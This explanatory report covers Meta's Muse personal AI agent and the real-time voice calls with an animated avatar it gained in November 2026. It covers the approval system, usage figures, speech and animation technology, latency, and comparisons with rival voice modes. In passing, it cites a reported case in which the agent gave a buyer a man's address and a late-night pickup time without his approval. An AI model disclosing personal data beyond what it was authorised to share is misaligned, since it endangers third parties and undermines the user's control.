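# Meta's Muse voice calls and avatars: comparison with rival voice modes and concerns about AI agents with a face

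## What is Muse, and what did Meta launch in November 2026?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026 as an app that worked much like a text-message thread. On 5 November 2026 Meta added real-time voice calls with an avatar, an animated on-screen character that gestures while it answers and reacts while the user talks. The avatar is a fuzzy cartoon creature named Jolly unless the user changes it.

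An AI agent is an AI system that can use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If a user asks about flights to Rome, a chatbot describes airlines and seasons, while an agent can open an airline's website, compare fares, fill in the passenger form and ask for permission to pay. In November, Meta added a face to a program that may be able to read its users' email and spend their money, which is a large part of why people argue about the face.

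### What the agent can do

In Meta's cloud, each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off share of a larger server that behaves like a separate computer. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch statement, describes the machine as having its own browser and holding both the agent and the user's data. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) reports that the machine also has a file system and a command terminal, which Muse can use to produce documents, web pages and small interactive tools such as a spending tracker.

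Users choose which accounts to connect and how much access to give. Someone might let Muse read their email but not send any. Muse also stores details from earlier conversations and uses them later without being asked. In one of Meta's examples, it checks friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Users can tell it to forget particular things.

Long tasks continue after the user closes the app, so the approval system is important. A second program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Muse can only propose an action, which Sentinel then allows, blocks or sends to the user for a decision. Sentinel sends purchases and outgoing emails to the user. If a user asks for a train ticket, for example, Muse finds one in its browser, but the user decides whether to buy it. If the user agrees to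 pay through Link, Stripe's payment service, Link generates a single-use card number so that the real card details stay hidden.

Muse does not ask again before carrying out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios they designed it this way because people who must approve every small action begin to approve by reflex. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Meta decides which tasks need fresh approval. One of the Muse stories NDTV lists is about a buyer who got a man's address and a late-night pickup time without his approval.

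Most of this is free. Meta sells two subscriptions for heavier use, at $20 and $100 a month, but Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the vast majority of users should find the free tier sufficient. The privacy of the arrangement is disputed. One reason, which TechRepublic notes, citing WIRED, is that only company policy, not a technical barrier, keeps Meta from accessing a user's machine.

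### From the September release to the November calls

At first, people communicated with Muse in writing, through its own app or WhatsApp. They could name their agent and create an avatar for it from the first day, but they could not have a live conversation with it.

Meta previewed that in its 23 September keynote at Connect, its annual conference in Menlo Park, California. The Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE lists real-time voice conversation among the new features in *Metaの個人AIエージェント「Muse」、AIグラスにも対応へ* (2026), with support for Meta's AI glasses to follow within months. *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (Fried, 2026) covers another device from the keynote, a keychain called Muse Charm.

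Jolly appeared at about the same time. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, called it Muse's "new mascot" two days after the keynote. Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, a hostile article of 24 September, likened it to a Labubu doll and complained that Wang had spent days posting memes of it. If Dellinger meant "days" literally, Jolly was circulating slightly before the conference.

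Dellinger's article and Sataua's *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (2 October 2026) criticize Meta's mascot and the agent behind it. Both came out more than a month before 5 November, when Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) introduced calls that let US users speak to the mascot and watch it answer.

### What a call is like

The user starts a call by tapping the phone icon in the top-right corner of the conversation screen. The two then talk aloud, and the user can interrupt Muse mid-sentence. Meta says the avatar's lips and facial expressions follow its speech, and that it also reacts while the user is talking (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI gets a voice chat mode with hundreds of voices*). Meta's press release, carried by WebWire as *Give Your Muse a Voice*, says the reactions are there so "you can tell it's following along". They serve some of the same purpose as a listener's nods,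 but a caller cannot tell from them alone whether the agent has understood the request correctly.

There are three ways to display a call:

- voice only, with no avatar on the screen
- the avatar alongside the written conversation
- the avatar at full screen, which Meta describes as talking "face to face"

Callers can therefore use Muse Voice without ever seeing Jolly's face, so any effect the face has on people is limited to callers who have it on. Neither Meta in its announcement nor Gangwar says which display a new caller sees first. This matters because many people never change a default.

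Users can also choose among hundreds of voices and switch whenever they like. Meta's own examples are a New Yorker and a pirate.

Meta suggests using the calls to plan a trip from a half-formed idea, or to rehearse a job interview or presentation. It also suggests giving Muse errands while walking or cooking, and says the agent works on them in the background as the conversation continues. For example, Muse may look up hotels while the caller is still describing a holiday.

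Wang promoted a more personal use in a post on 5 November, which Gangwar reproduces. He wrote that he had asked Muse for advice about a "sticky situation" that day, and called the agent "sage and calm as always". The post is promotional, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary people use the feature, but it shows that a senior Meta executive was happy to present Muse as a confidant on the day the calls came out.

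Wang's post also says that users can "video chat" with Muse. Meta's announcement describes video of the avatar being shown to the user, but does not mention video from the user's camera.

### Where it works, and what happened to the glasses and the Charm

Muse Voice works in the Muse app on mobile phones, on the web and on Mac computers. It is available only in the United States, and Wang described it as "out for everyone" there. People have been able to exchange written messages with Muse on WhatsApp since September, but Meta does not list WhatsApp among the places that support calls.

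On 5 November Meta promised that voice conversations were "coming soon" to its AI glasses and Muse Charm. The Charm has since gone on sale. Tsai (2026), in *Muse Charm*, quotes a MacRumors report that Meta opened orders on 1 December, at $299, for a launch on 3 December. Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) confirms the launch date and says that people can buy the device through Muse or in Meta's own shops. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) describes a touchscreen of roughly two inches that mostly shows the mascot, a side button that wakes the agent, two cameras, and a 5G connection that lets the device work without a phone after setup. Voice is the main way to control it. According to Meta's product page, buyers can choose the agent's name, look and voice.

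People can now also talk to Muse and see its character on the Charm, a second device that clips to a bag. It is less clear whether the Charm offers the same open-ended calls as the app. TechSpot describes pressing a button and then asking a question or assigning a task, which sounds more like giving an order than holding a conversation, and does not mention interruption.

Meta has moved more slowly on its AI glasses. Its launch statement of 8 September said that Muse was "coming soon" to them. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, reported the plan again from Connect, and on 5 November Meta still described voice on the glasses as "coming soon". There was no sign of a release by early December.

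### Products with similar names

Meta uses the name "Muse" for a family of products, several of which involve speech, so readers can easily mistake a report about one for a report about another.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Muse | The personal AI agent, on sale and free to use since 8 September 2026 |
| Muse Voice | The voice calls and animated avatars in the Muse app, from 5 November 2026 |
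| Muse Realtime Voice | The model that produces Muse's speech during a call |
| Muse Realtime Avatar | The model that produces the moving face and body |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | A dictation model that turns speech into text |
| Muse Spark | The general AI model behind Muse at its release |
| Voice conversations in the Meta AI app | An earlier feature of a different app |

Wang's post uses the name "Muse Voice", while Meta's announcement uses only "voice and expressive avatars". Muse Voice Transcribe, despite its name, is a separate product released shortly before the agent. Hall explains in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* that it transcribes speech in real time, distinguishes more than 20 speakers in a recording and detects when someone has finished talking. It does not generate speech. Mac users hold down a key to dictate into any application,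 and developers can pay to build the model into their own products.

The last row of the table, Muse Spark, is more confusing. Meta released this model in April, five months before the Muse agent, according to The New York Times' *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. Meta also used the model in its general chatbot, the Meta AI app. Particle.news' *Meta Pushes Muse Spark Across Apps With New Meta AI Features* describes voice chats there in which people could interrupt, switch topics or change languages. A headline about "Muse Spark voice" may therefore have nothing to do with the Muse agent. The November launch brought the style of conversation Meta already offered in that app to an agent with access to the user's accounts, and added an animated character.

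### How many people use Muse

The best public download figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app downloads and use. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) notes that TechCrunch published them in October, and Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reports them in more detail. Sensor Tower put total downloads since September at 10.9 million, including 10.2 million in the United States. Only 11 other apps had ever passed 10 million US downloads in their first 40 days.

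Downloads overstate regular use, since many people try an app only once. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier but fewer than one for every four downloads. It also found that 30% of US users were still using Muse after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rival AI apps. By the same firm's estimate, Meta spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October, up from 23% in September. Meta could also promote Muse to the 3.6 billion people who use its other apps every day. Advertising helps explain the downloads but is a weaker explanation for why people kept using the app.

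All of these numbers predate the voice calls. They roughly indicate how many people had Muse on their phones when the calls launched, but not how many have since made a call or kept the avatar on the screen.

### Four terms

The debate about Muse's face relies on a few words that people often use loosely.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human, and designers can encourage it. *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which wrote about a month before the calls launched that companies give agents cute characters to make them seem more "approachable, distinct and trustworthy". Meta's invitation to speak to Muse "as you do with real people" also encourages anthropomorphism.

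In this report, an AI system is embodied when it has a visible face or body. Muse has an on-screen avatar, not a robot body.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the AI. It becomes dependence when the user finds the AI hard to do without and the bond harms their life. A person can anthropomorphise Jolly and laugh at its expressions without being attached to it.

An AI companion is an AI system that people design or use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. The Ammon News article opens by calling Muse Meta's "AI companion" but goes on to describe an app for getting tasks done, and Meta's launch statement calls Muse a "personal AI agent" throughout. The companion label is still hard to rule out, because the definition includes how people use a system. The same software that is an assistant to someone who calls it once a month to book a train may be a companion to someone who calls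 it every evening to talk over the day.

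## How does Muse produce a voice and a moving face in real time?

One of Meta's two demonstrations of Muse Voice is a mock job interview. According to 智东西's *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026), a Chinese report from the day after the launch, the caller asks Muse to play a hiring manager and to email the recruiter afterwards to confirm a date. Muse, wearing a cowboy hat, asks about the caller's background, and the caller mentions ten years in sales.

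When the caller stops talking, the system has to detect that they have finished, work out a reply, turn it into speech, and move the character's mouth and body to match. The first sound and picture of that reply reportedly reach the caller in a little under 0.9 seconds. A few years ago, voice assistants could take several seconds to produce the sound alone.

### The older chain and its delays

Those assistants usually chained three programs. A speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read the reply aloud.

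Converting speech to a transcript loses most of what a voice conveys besides words. "I've done ten years in sales" can sound proud or weary, which an interview coach would want to know, but the recogniser produces the same text either way. The synthesiser has a similar problem because it has to set the tone from written words alone. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes both problems in ChatGPT's older voice mode, which could not pick up tone, background noise or multiple speakers, and could not laugh or sing.

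OpenAI also reported average delays for that older mode of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In the simplest chains, each program waits for the one before it to finish, so the delays add up.

Engineers can shorten the wait by overlapping the stages. NVIDIA's *Which streaming speech recognition model delivers the lowest end to end latency*, a page promoting the chipmaker's own products, recommends recognising speech in 80-millisecond slices, choosing a smaller language model that produces its first word sooner, and playing the start of the reply before the model has written the end. NVIDIA says the synthesiser then delivers its first sound in 78 milliseconds and the three stages together take under a second on its own hardware. That total excludes the time data takes to travel over the internet, which would add to a caller's wait.

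The recogniser can also add delay. OpenAI's widely used Whisper was built for recordings. A later project, Whisper-Streaming, adapted it to live speech by repeatedly running it on the last few seconds of sound and merging the overlapping transcripts. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, designed a recogniser for live use that normally runs slightly behind the speaker. When the speaker stops, it processes the remaining sound faster than real time, so the full transcript is ready after about 125 milliseconds.

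A well-tuned chain can therefore be quick, although its loss of tone is harder to fix than its delay. The chain also has an advantage for an agent like Muse, because engineers can easily log the intermediate text, check it and pass it to other software.

### Models that work on speech directly

A direct speech model can reply without a finished transcript. Software cuts the incoming sound into very short slices and converts each into a few numerical codes, much as a language model splits text into fragments of words. The model learns to predict which codes come next, and a decoder turns its predictions back into sound. The codes preserve pitch, pace and hesitation along with the words, so the model can in principle respond differently to a nervous voice than to a confident one.

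Défossez and colleagues at Kyutai built a system of this kind, described in *Moshi* (2024). Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step it predicts a little text as well as the sound, because the researchers found that its speech made more sense when the words ran slightly ahead of the audio. The model therefore still uses text, but not all the information has to pass through it. The researchers reported a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice.

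Meta's speech model, Muse Realtime Voice, appears to be similar to these systems. IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says that the model generates what to say and how to say it at the same time. In the interview, it would produce the hiring manager's next question and its tone together, without a separate program to read the question aloud.

That is a change from Muse's original model, Muse Spark, which accepted speech but produced only text, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Any product that used it for spoken conversation needed another system to generate the voice.

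It is less clear which model does the thinking during a call. A fast speech model might do all of it, or it might keep the conversation going while a larger, slower model handles anything difficult. Gangwar mentions that Meta has released two further models, called Muse Wonder, since September, but does not say whether either is used in calls. This matters for the interview caller, who also wants an email sent, because some part of the system has to pass that request to the agent and its tools. If the date is lost at that step, the email can be wrong even when the conversation sounds perfect.

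### How a system knows when to speak

Early voice assistants and their users took turns speaking, as people do on walkie-talkies. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the telephone, where they constantly say "mm-hm" over each other and start answering before a question has quite finished.

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for silence. A program called a voice activity detector distinguishes speech from other sound, and a timer starts when the speech stops. If the timer is too short, the system will interrupt a caller who says "I've done ten years in sales, and..." and pauses to think, but a longer timer makes every reply feel slow. A half-second timer alone would take up more than half of Muse's reported delay.

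Better detectors also use the speaker's words and intonation. "And" at the end of a phrase suggests that more is coming, while a falling pitch after a complete sentence suggests that the speaker has finished. Hall reports that Meta's dictation model, Muse Voice Transcribe, has its own end-of-speech detector and also determines how much audio to process before finalizing a word. It is unknown whether Meta uses the same detector in Muse's calls.

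Interruptions need a different set of steps. While Muse is speaking, the system has to:

- remove the sound of its own voice from what the microphone picks up
- work out whether the caller wants the floor or is only murmuring agreement
- stop the speech, and stop the mouth along with it
- throw away any sound and video that it has prepared but not played
- keep a record of how much of the reply the caller actually heard

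The last step matters because the model may have generated three sentences when the caller has heard only one. If the system continues as though the caller heard all three, it will skip what the caller missed, and if it loses its place, it may start again from the beginning.

Some early users described a fault of roughly this kind. 智东西 gathered reactions on 6 November, after the launch. Many people liked how naturally the character's movements followed its voice, but others said that Muse repeated itself after an interruption or cut in before they had finished. A detector that ends turns too early would cause the second problem. These were a handful of posts from the first day, so they are weak evidence of how often either problem occurs.

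A full-duplex model follows two streams of sound, one for each speaker, and continually predicts its own, including its silences, so it doesn't need a separate system to detect whose turn it is. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues at Meta trained an early version on 2,000 hours of telephone calls, with each speaker on a separate channel and no text. It learned to generate pauses, overlaps and laughter at plausible moments, although what the voices said often made little sense.

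When Meta launched the Meta AI app in April 2025, it also included an optional demonstration of full-duplex speech. The press release for Muse's calls, on WebWire, advertises "fluid conversations in real time" but does not use the term "full-duplex". The ability to interrupt Muse does not prove that its voice model is full-duplex, because a walkie-talkie design with a good interruption detector would also let callers cut in. The avatar's reactions while the caller is speaking are slightly better evidence, because some part of the system must be processing the caller's voice as it arrives.

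### Where the face comes from

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Connect conference in September that the company had trained a new real-time model to animate Muse as it talked, according to 智东西. By November the model was called Muse Realtime Avatar. IT之家 reports that it generates expressions, lip shapes and body movements from the same data stream that Muse Realtime Voice produces.

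The more common method is to finish the sound first and then fit a face to it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Real-time Virtual Humans* describes a fast example from researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Their system turns a voice recording into a video portrait with moving lips, after a delay of 140 to 215 milliseconds. It uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with visual noise and removing it in steps. The researchers reached real-time speed partly by training the model to need fewer steps and by storing its numbers less precisely.

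A shared stream could help in two ways. One is timing. Lips often move before a sound is heard. For example, a speaker has to close their mouth before making the "b" in "background". An animation model that receives only finished sound must delay the sound briefly or draw the lips late. If it receives the speech model's output at an earlier stage, it can close the mouth on time.

The International Telecommunication Union's *Relative timing of sound and vision for broadcasting* (1998) found that viewers begin to notice a mismatch between sound and picture when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. At Muse's reported frame rate, 45 milliseconds is a little more than one frame.

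The avatar's expressions could also improve. If the voice model has selected a sceptical tone for the hiring manager's next question, the avatar model could raise an eyebrow without having to infer scepticism from the sound. IT之家's description is consistent with this, but is not detailed enough to confirm that the stream carries information about tone in a form the avatar model can use.

The model also has to animate many kinds of bodies. Users can replace Jolly with a person, an animal or another character, and Alexandr Wang's Muse is a white dog called Euler who wears a green jacket. Animators traditionally build a digital skeleton for each character by hand, which is hardly possible when millions of users can invent their own. A model that generates the images directly needs no hand-built skeleton, and the reported output, a fixed-size video stream, suggests that Meta uses this method.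 Meta probably runs the model on its servers, since a phone that drew Jolly itself would not need to receive video.

### The delay, frame by frame

According to IT之家, Meta says Muse produces vertical video of 448 by 768 pixels at 25 frames a second, and the first sound and picture of a response arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking. These figures are not in the press release, which refers readers to a research post called *Bringing Your Muse to Life* for more on the technology.

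The picture has 344,064 pixels, about a sixth as many as a 1,080 by 1,920 phone screen, so the phone has to enlarge it considerably in the full-screen display. The enlargement is less noticeable with a fuzzy cartoon like Jolly than it would be with a human face, because viewers don't expect a cartoon to show details such as pores.

Muse's frame rate is also ordinary. Cinema uses 24 frames a second, and Meituan's researchers reported up to 78 for a 384-by-384-pixel portrait. That is 11.5 million pixels a second, compared with 8.6 million for Muse. The comparison is rough, because the hardware may differ and Muse animates gestures as well as a face. Connecting the pictures to a live conversation with an agent was harder for Meta than producing them at this rate.

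At 25 frames a second, about 22 frames pass in the 870 milliseconds between the caller's last word and the start of the reply. If the avatar moves while it listens, the caller sees a listening face during that time, which is more comfortable to look at than a still image or a loading symbol.

People reply much faster. Stivers and colleagues, in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, ranging from almost zero for Japanese speakers to 469 milliseconds for Danish speakers.

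People can reply this quickly only because they plan ahead. Levinson and Torreira write in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015) that a person needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word. A listener who answers after 200 milliseconds must therefore have started preparing while the other person was still talking. A voice system that starts processing only when a turn ends can't use that time to prepare its reply.

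In-person conversation may be too strict a standard for something that looks like a video call. Boland and colleagues found in *Zoom disrupts the rhythm of conversation* (2022) that the average gap between speakers was 135 milliseconds in person and 487 over Zoom.

| Gap before a reply | Milliseconds | Frames at 25 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten languages, average (Stivers and colleagues) | about 200 | 5 |
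| Danish, the slowest of the ten | 469 | 12 |
| People talking over Zoom (Boland and colleagues) | 487 | 12 |
| Muse, as IT之家 reports | about 870 | 22 |
| ChatGPT's older voice mode with GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2,800 | 70 |

Muse's delay is more than four times the usual gap between speakers in person, but less than twice the gap on Zoom. It is also within the one-second limit that NVIDIA, citing research on voice interfaces, sets for natural-feeling conversation.

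Listeners can still read an unintended meaning into a gap of this length. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions of "trouble" in conversation*, played people recorded exchanges with silences of different lengths before the reply. The longer the silence, the less willing the person answering seemed. When a caller asks Muse "Was that a good answer?" and hears nothing for 870 milliseconds, they may take the pause for doubt, when it is only the time the computers need.

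IT之家 does not say whether 870 milliseconds is an average or a good result, or whether Meta measured it in a laboratory or on ordinary phone connections. A caller on a weak mobile signal may wait longer. The figure also covers only the first sound and picture, which could be a "hmm" and a tilt of the head. If the caller asks for the price of a flight, Muse still has to get it from a website, so the answer may take longer.

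Meta's press release does not disclose the architecture or size of the two models, the recordings used to train them, or how often the system misjudges the end of a turn. Meta also withheld Muse Spark's size, architecture and training data in April, according to *Life After Llama*.

### How an avatar can react while it listens

Lip movements can follow the avatar's own speech. A listening avatar has no speech to follow, so its movements must come from somewhere else.

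Meta's researchers had worked on this problem before Muse existed. *Modeling natural conversational dynamics* (Harris, 2025) describes a family of models from the company's research division that generate facial expressions and gestures from the sound and video of two people. The researchers call them dyadic motion models (a dyad is a pair). An ordinary animation model generates how a person moves when saying something, while a dyadic model also generates how they move in response to what someone else is saying to them.

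To train the models, Meta needed recordings of people listening, but most video shows people talking. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal et al., 2025) describes the more than 4,000 hours of face-to-face conversation that Meta collected from over 4,000 participants. Some of it is everyday talk and some is improvised from prompts. Because both people were recorded, a model can learn what one tends to do at each moment while the other speaks. For instance, a listener might nod when the speaker pauses after a clause, or smile just after the speaker does.

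The researchers also made versions with adjustable expressiveness, so a designer can make the same character react more or less strongly to the same words. In another version, a person talked with a language model instead of another person, and the motion model supplied the AI's body movements. This was already close to what Muse does in a call.

Neither the press release nor IT之家 links Muse Realtime Avatar to that research, though it may be the finished product. The two also appear to differ in at least one way. The 2025 models could use video of the other person, whereas Muse may have no view of the caller. If Muse receives only audio, it can react to a sigh but not to a silent frown.

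The research shows that a model can produce a convincing nod without working out what the caller said. A dyadic motion model learns which movements usually accompany which sounds, so it can nod at the right moment because the caller's pitch fell and a pause followed. Jolly's nod is generated, and it does not show that the agent has understood.

People also sometimes nod without listening, but their inattention tends to show. In *Listeners as co-narrators* (2000), Bavelas, Coates and Johnson had people tell a listener a story about a narrow escape. Some listeners were secretly counting the words that began with "t". They produced far fewer of the reactions that depend on the plot, such as wincing at the right moment, and the storytellers told their stories less well as a result. A speaker can learn something from a human listener's face because the same mind has to follow the story and move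 the face.

Muse may use separate models to animate the avatar and to understand the caller. If so, the avatar could nod at the right moments while the agent writes down the wrong date for an interview. If Muse Realtime Avatar draws on the voice model's processing while the caller speaks, its reactions might partly reflect the caller's meaning, but the agent could still get details wrong. The caller can check the date more reliably in the email to the recruiter, when the agent submits it for approval.

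## How does Muse differ from rival voice modes, and was it the first with a face?

OpenAI connected ChatGPT's voice mode to email, calendars and the workplace chat service Slack on 23 September 2026, the day Meta previewed Muse's calls at Connect. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, called the earlier lack of these connections "a big disconnect". When Meta released Muse Voice six weeks later, users could already rehearse a job interview aloud with ChatGPT and then ask it to email the recruiter.

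The claim that Muse's face set it apart from voice-only rivals is only partly right. ChatGPT and most of its competitors already showed something useful on the screen while they talked, and several companies had released talking characters before Meta did.

### ChatGPT's voice mode

ChatGPT is the closest rival for this comparison because it also combines live speech with access to a user's accounts. Its voice mode runs on GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that OpenAI introduced in July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model regularly checks whether it should speak, search the web or start another task, so it can begin a search while the user is still describing what they want. It passes complex requests to a larger model and keeps talking while that model works.

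OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* describes three places where people can use the feature. In an ordinary chat, they can ask questions and use connected apps. In ChatGPT Work, which handles longer tasks, they can ask for a presentation or have the system operate a web browser. An unfinished task can continue in writing after the call. In the desktop app, they can check on several agents in one conversation.

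Meta advertises something similar for Muse, which also works on errands during a call. OpenAI is more specific about how approval works. ChatGPT does not accept spoken approval, so the user has to press a button on the screen when an action needs permission. The rule guards against a misheard "yes", or a "yes" from someone else in the room. It also means that users can't finish some tasks hands-free, for example while cooking.

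Meta suggests using Muse in just that situation, while making dinner. Meta's announcement on WebWire does not explain whether a caller can approve a purchase or an email aloud. If so, Muse is more convenient than ChatGPT but more likely to act on something it misheard. Otherwise, both products require a tap on the phone to finish a hands-free errand.

The two companies also use the screen differently. ChatGPT's voice mode originally filled it with an animated orb. OpenAI later moved spoken conversations into the normal chat window. Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* describes a demonstration in which the app showed a transcript, a map of popular bakeries and photographs of pastries. In the current version, the text of each reply appears as ChatGPT speaks it.

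A map is more useful than a face to someone choosing a bakery, but a face makes more sense in a mock interview, where the caller wants to practice talking to somebody. Muse can show its avatar beside the written conversation, though a phone has little room for both. At full screen, the avatar takes up space that a rival voice mode could use to show a hotel's price or an interview date.

ChatGPT could also receive live video, which Meta has not announced for Muse's calls. In November, eligible subscribers had to switch to an older voice mode called Advanced on their phones to use it, because GPT-Live doesn't support a camera feed or screen sharing. OpenAI is retiring Advanced for ordinary conversation on 11 December. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, says live video and screen sharing will keep running on Advanced until GPT-Live can handle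 them.

Meta may be working on something similar. *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reported on 27 September that the company was preparing calls in a web browser and a way for Muse to keep watching the user's screen. The browser calls arrived on 5 November, but Meta did not mention screen viewing in that day's announcement.

There are smaller differences too:

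- **Voices:** Muse offers hundreds. OpenAI's help page lists nine general voices and 15 additional ones, most of them for particular languages.
- **Time limits:** People on ChatGPT's free plan get limited access to a smaller voice model. The Plus plan includes three hours of conversation in any 24-hour period.
- **Changing voice:** Choosing another ChatGPT voice in the middle of a conversation starts a new call in the same chat.

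Some of Muse's early callers complained that it interrupted them. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in ChatGPT and attributes it to background noise, long pauses and other people's voices. It suggests that users who want to think aloud start by asking ChatGPT to wait until they request an answer, although a long pause may still trigger a reply.

### The other voice modes

Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had spoken assistants before Muse. The table describes Muse and ChatGPT as of November 2026. The other rows describe features introduced or demonstrated by the end of 2025, so those products may have gained features since.

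| Voice mode | Can the user interrupt? | Can it see through the camera or screen? | What appears while it speaks? | Can it use personal accounts during a call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Voice (November 2026) | Yes | Meta has announced neither for calls | A generated avatar, alone or beside the conversation, unless the user chooses voice only | Yes, with approval for purchases and outgoing emails |
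| ChatGPT Voice (November 2026) | Yes | Not with GPT-Live; both with the older Advanced mode on phones | Text of the reply, with maps, pictures and other visual results | Yes, through connected apps, with any approval on the screen |
| Gemini Live (2025) | Yes | Both | An animated glow, or the camera picture | Yes, in Google apps such as Calendar and Tasks |
| Claude's voice mode (2025) | Unclear | No live video, but users can discuss images | Key points of the reply as text | It could read Gmail and Google Calendar for paying users |
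| Alexa+ (2025) | Yes, with the wake word | Amazon demonstrated camera use on a device with a screen | A blue bar, with text and pictures on devices that have a screen | Yes, including shopping and bookings |
| Microsoft Copilot (2025) | Yes | Both | Mico, an optional animated character | It could search linked email and files, but use during a call is unclear |
| Grok (2025) | Yes | Camera | A simple animation, or a 3D character in companion mode | xAI had not announced this for its characters |

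Google's Gemini Live could already use a camera and a calendar in the same conversation in 2025, which Muse cannot do on a call. Someone could point a phone at a concert poster and ask Gemini Live to save the date, while a Muse caller has to read the date aloud or send a picture in the written chat.

Amazon also had a head start with errands. It began releasing Alexa+ in the United States in March 2025 and connected it to services for ordering groceries, booking restaurant tables and calling taxis. "Voice-only" accurately describes the screenless speakers through which many people use Alexa, but not the Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a display.

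Claude's voice mode was narrower in 2025. Paying users could ask it about their email and appointments. Reading an inbox carries less risk than sending messages from it, so describing both as "account access" would hide that difference.

### Is Muse faster or better to talk to?

There is no good evidence on how Muse compares with OpenAI's GPT-Live, because the two companies have published different measures. Meta has published a delay of about 870 milliseconds for Muse. SiliconANGLE reports that the first version of GPT-Live scored 75.5 on OpenAI's own tests of how pleasant its voice models are, well ahead of ChatGPT's previous voice model. Meta has not published a score on those tests.

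Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of Muse Voice with the voice modes in the table. Independent firms such as Artificial Analysis test speech models, but they usually test the versions sold to software developers, and a consumer app adds its own delays.

A fair comparison would use the same questions, phone and connection, and would time when the useful part of the answer begins as well as the first sound. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe an October update that gave the voice mode a wider range of short phrases to tell users it is searching. A quick "let me check" would make ChatGPT seem faster at answering than it is in a test that timed only the first sound. Testers would also need to count interruptions, since the faster product could still be more annoying to use.

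### Three ways to animate a character

Companies use the word "avatar" for several different things. The simplest is a still picture or a looping animation. ChatGPT's old orb was similar, as it moved during a conversation but had no face or lips. A loop can show that a system is listening or busy, but its movement stays the same whatever the assistant is discussing.

In prepared animation, artists build a character with a set of mouth shapes, expressions and gestures. While the assistant talks, software picks a mouth shape for each sound, such as closed lips for "b" and rounded lips for "oo". The language model or another program can pick a gesture to go with the words, such as a wave for "hello". Many video games animate their characters this way. It can look good and takes little computing power to run on a phone, but the character can make only the movements that its artists prepared or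 that the software can build from them.

Muse Realtime Avatar appears to use generated video, in which a model produces the images during the conversation. This lets users invent characters that no artist has prepared. IT之家 reports that Meta also showed users making their avatar dance and sharing the result on Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp.

Generated video costs more to run. gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026), published on the day Muse Voice launched, describes the engineering behind Runway Characters, a product for live conversation with a generated character. Runway's video model has 57 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and produces 24 frames a second. Runway has cut the hardware it needs from eight H100s, which are powerful Nvidia data-centre chips, to four. The system handles each request separately, so those four chips appear to serve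 one conversation at a time.

If one in ten of Muse's estimated 2.5 million daily users made one ten-minute call a day, about 1,700 people would be on a call at an average moment. With Runway's arrangement, those calls would use roughly 7,000 chips, and more in the evening if that is when people call. Meta has not disclosed how many chips a Muse call uses, and its video is small enough that the real number may be much lower. Still, the hardware needed helps explain why companies offered generated faces to businesses and paying customers, or as limited experiments, before anyone gave them to millions of people.

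Users may not notice which method a company has chosen, and a person who warms to a cartoon is unlikely to ask how the software drew it. A well-made puppet can look livelier than mediocre generated video. The technical difference matters for deciding what Meta did first, but it does not show that Muse's face affects people more than an older character's did.

### Characters that came before Jolly

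Replika is one of the oldest examples still in use. Luka released it in 2017 as a chatbot for ongoing personal conversation, and later added a customisable 3D body and voice calls. Users could talk aloud with an AI character years before Muse existed. The body was a premade 3D model, and Luka sold the app as a companion, not as a way to send email or buy train tickets.

Meta made its own first attempt in 2023. *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta's plan to catch up on AI* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes more than a dozen characters based on celebrities, including Snoop Dogg, Kendall Jenner and Tom Brady, for use in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Zuckerberg played a Dungeons & Dragons-style game with the Snoop Dogg character on stage.

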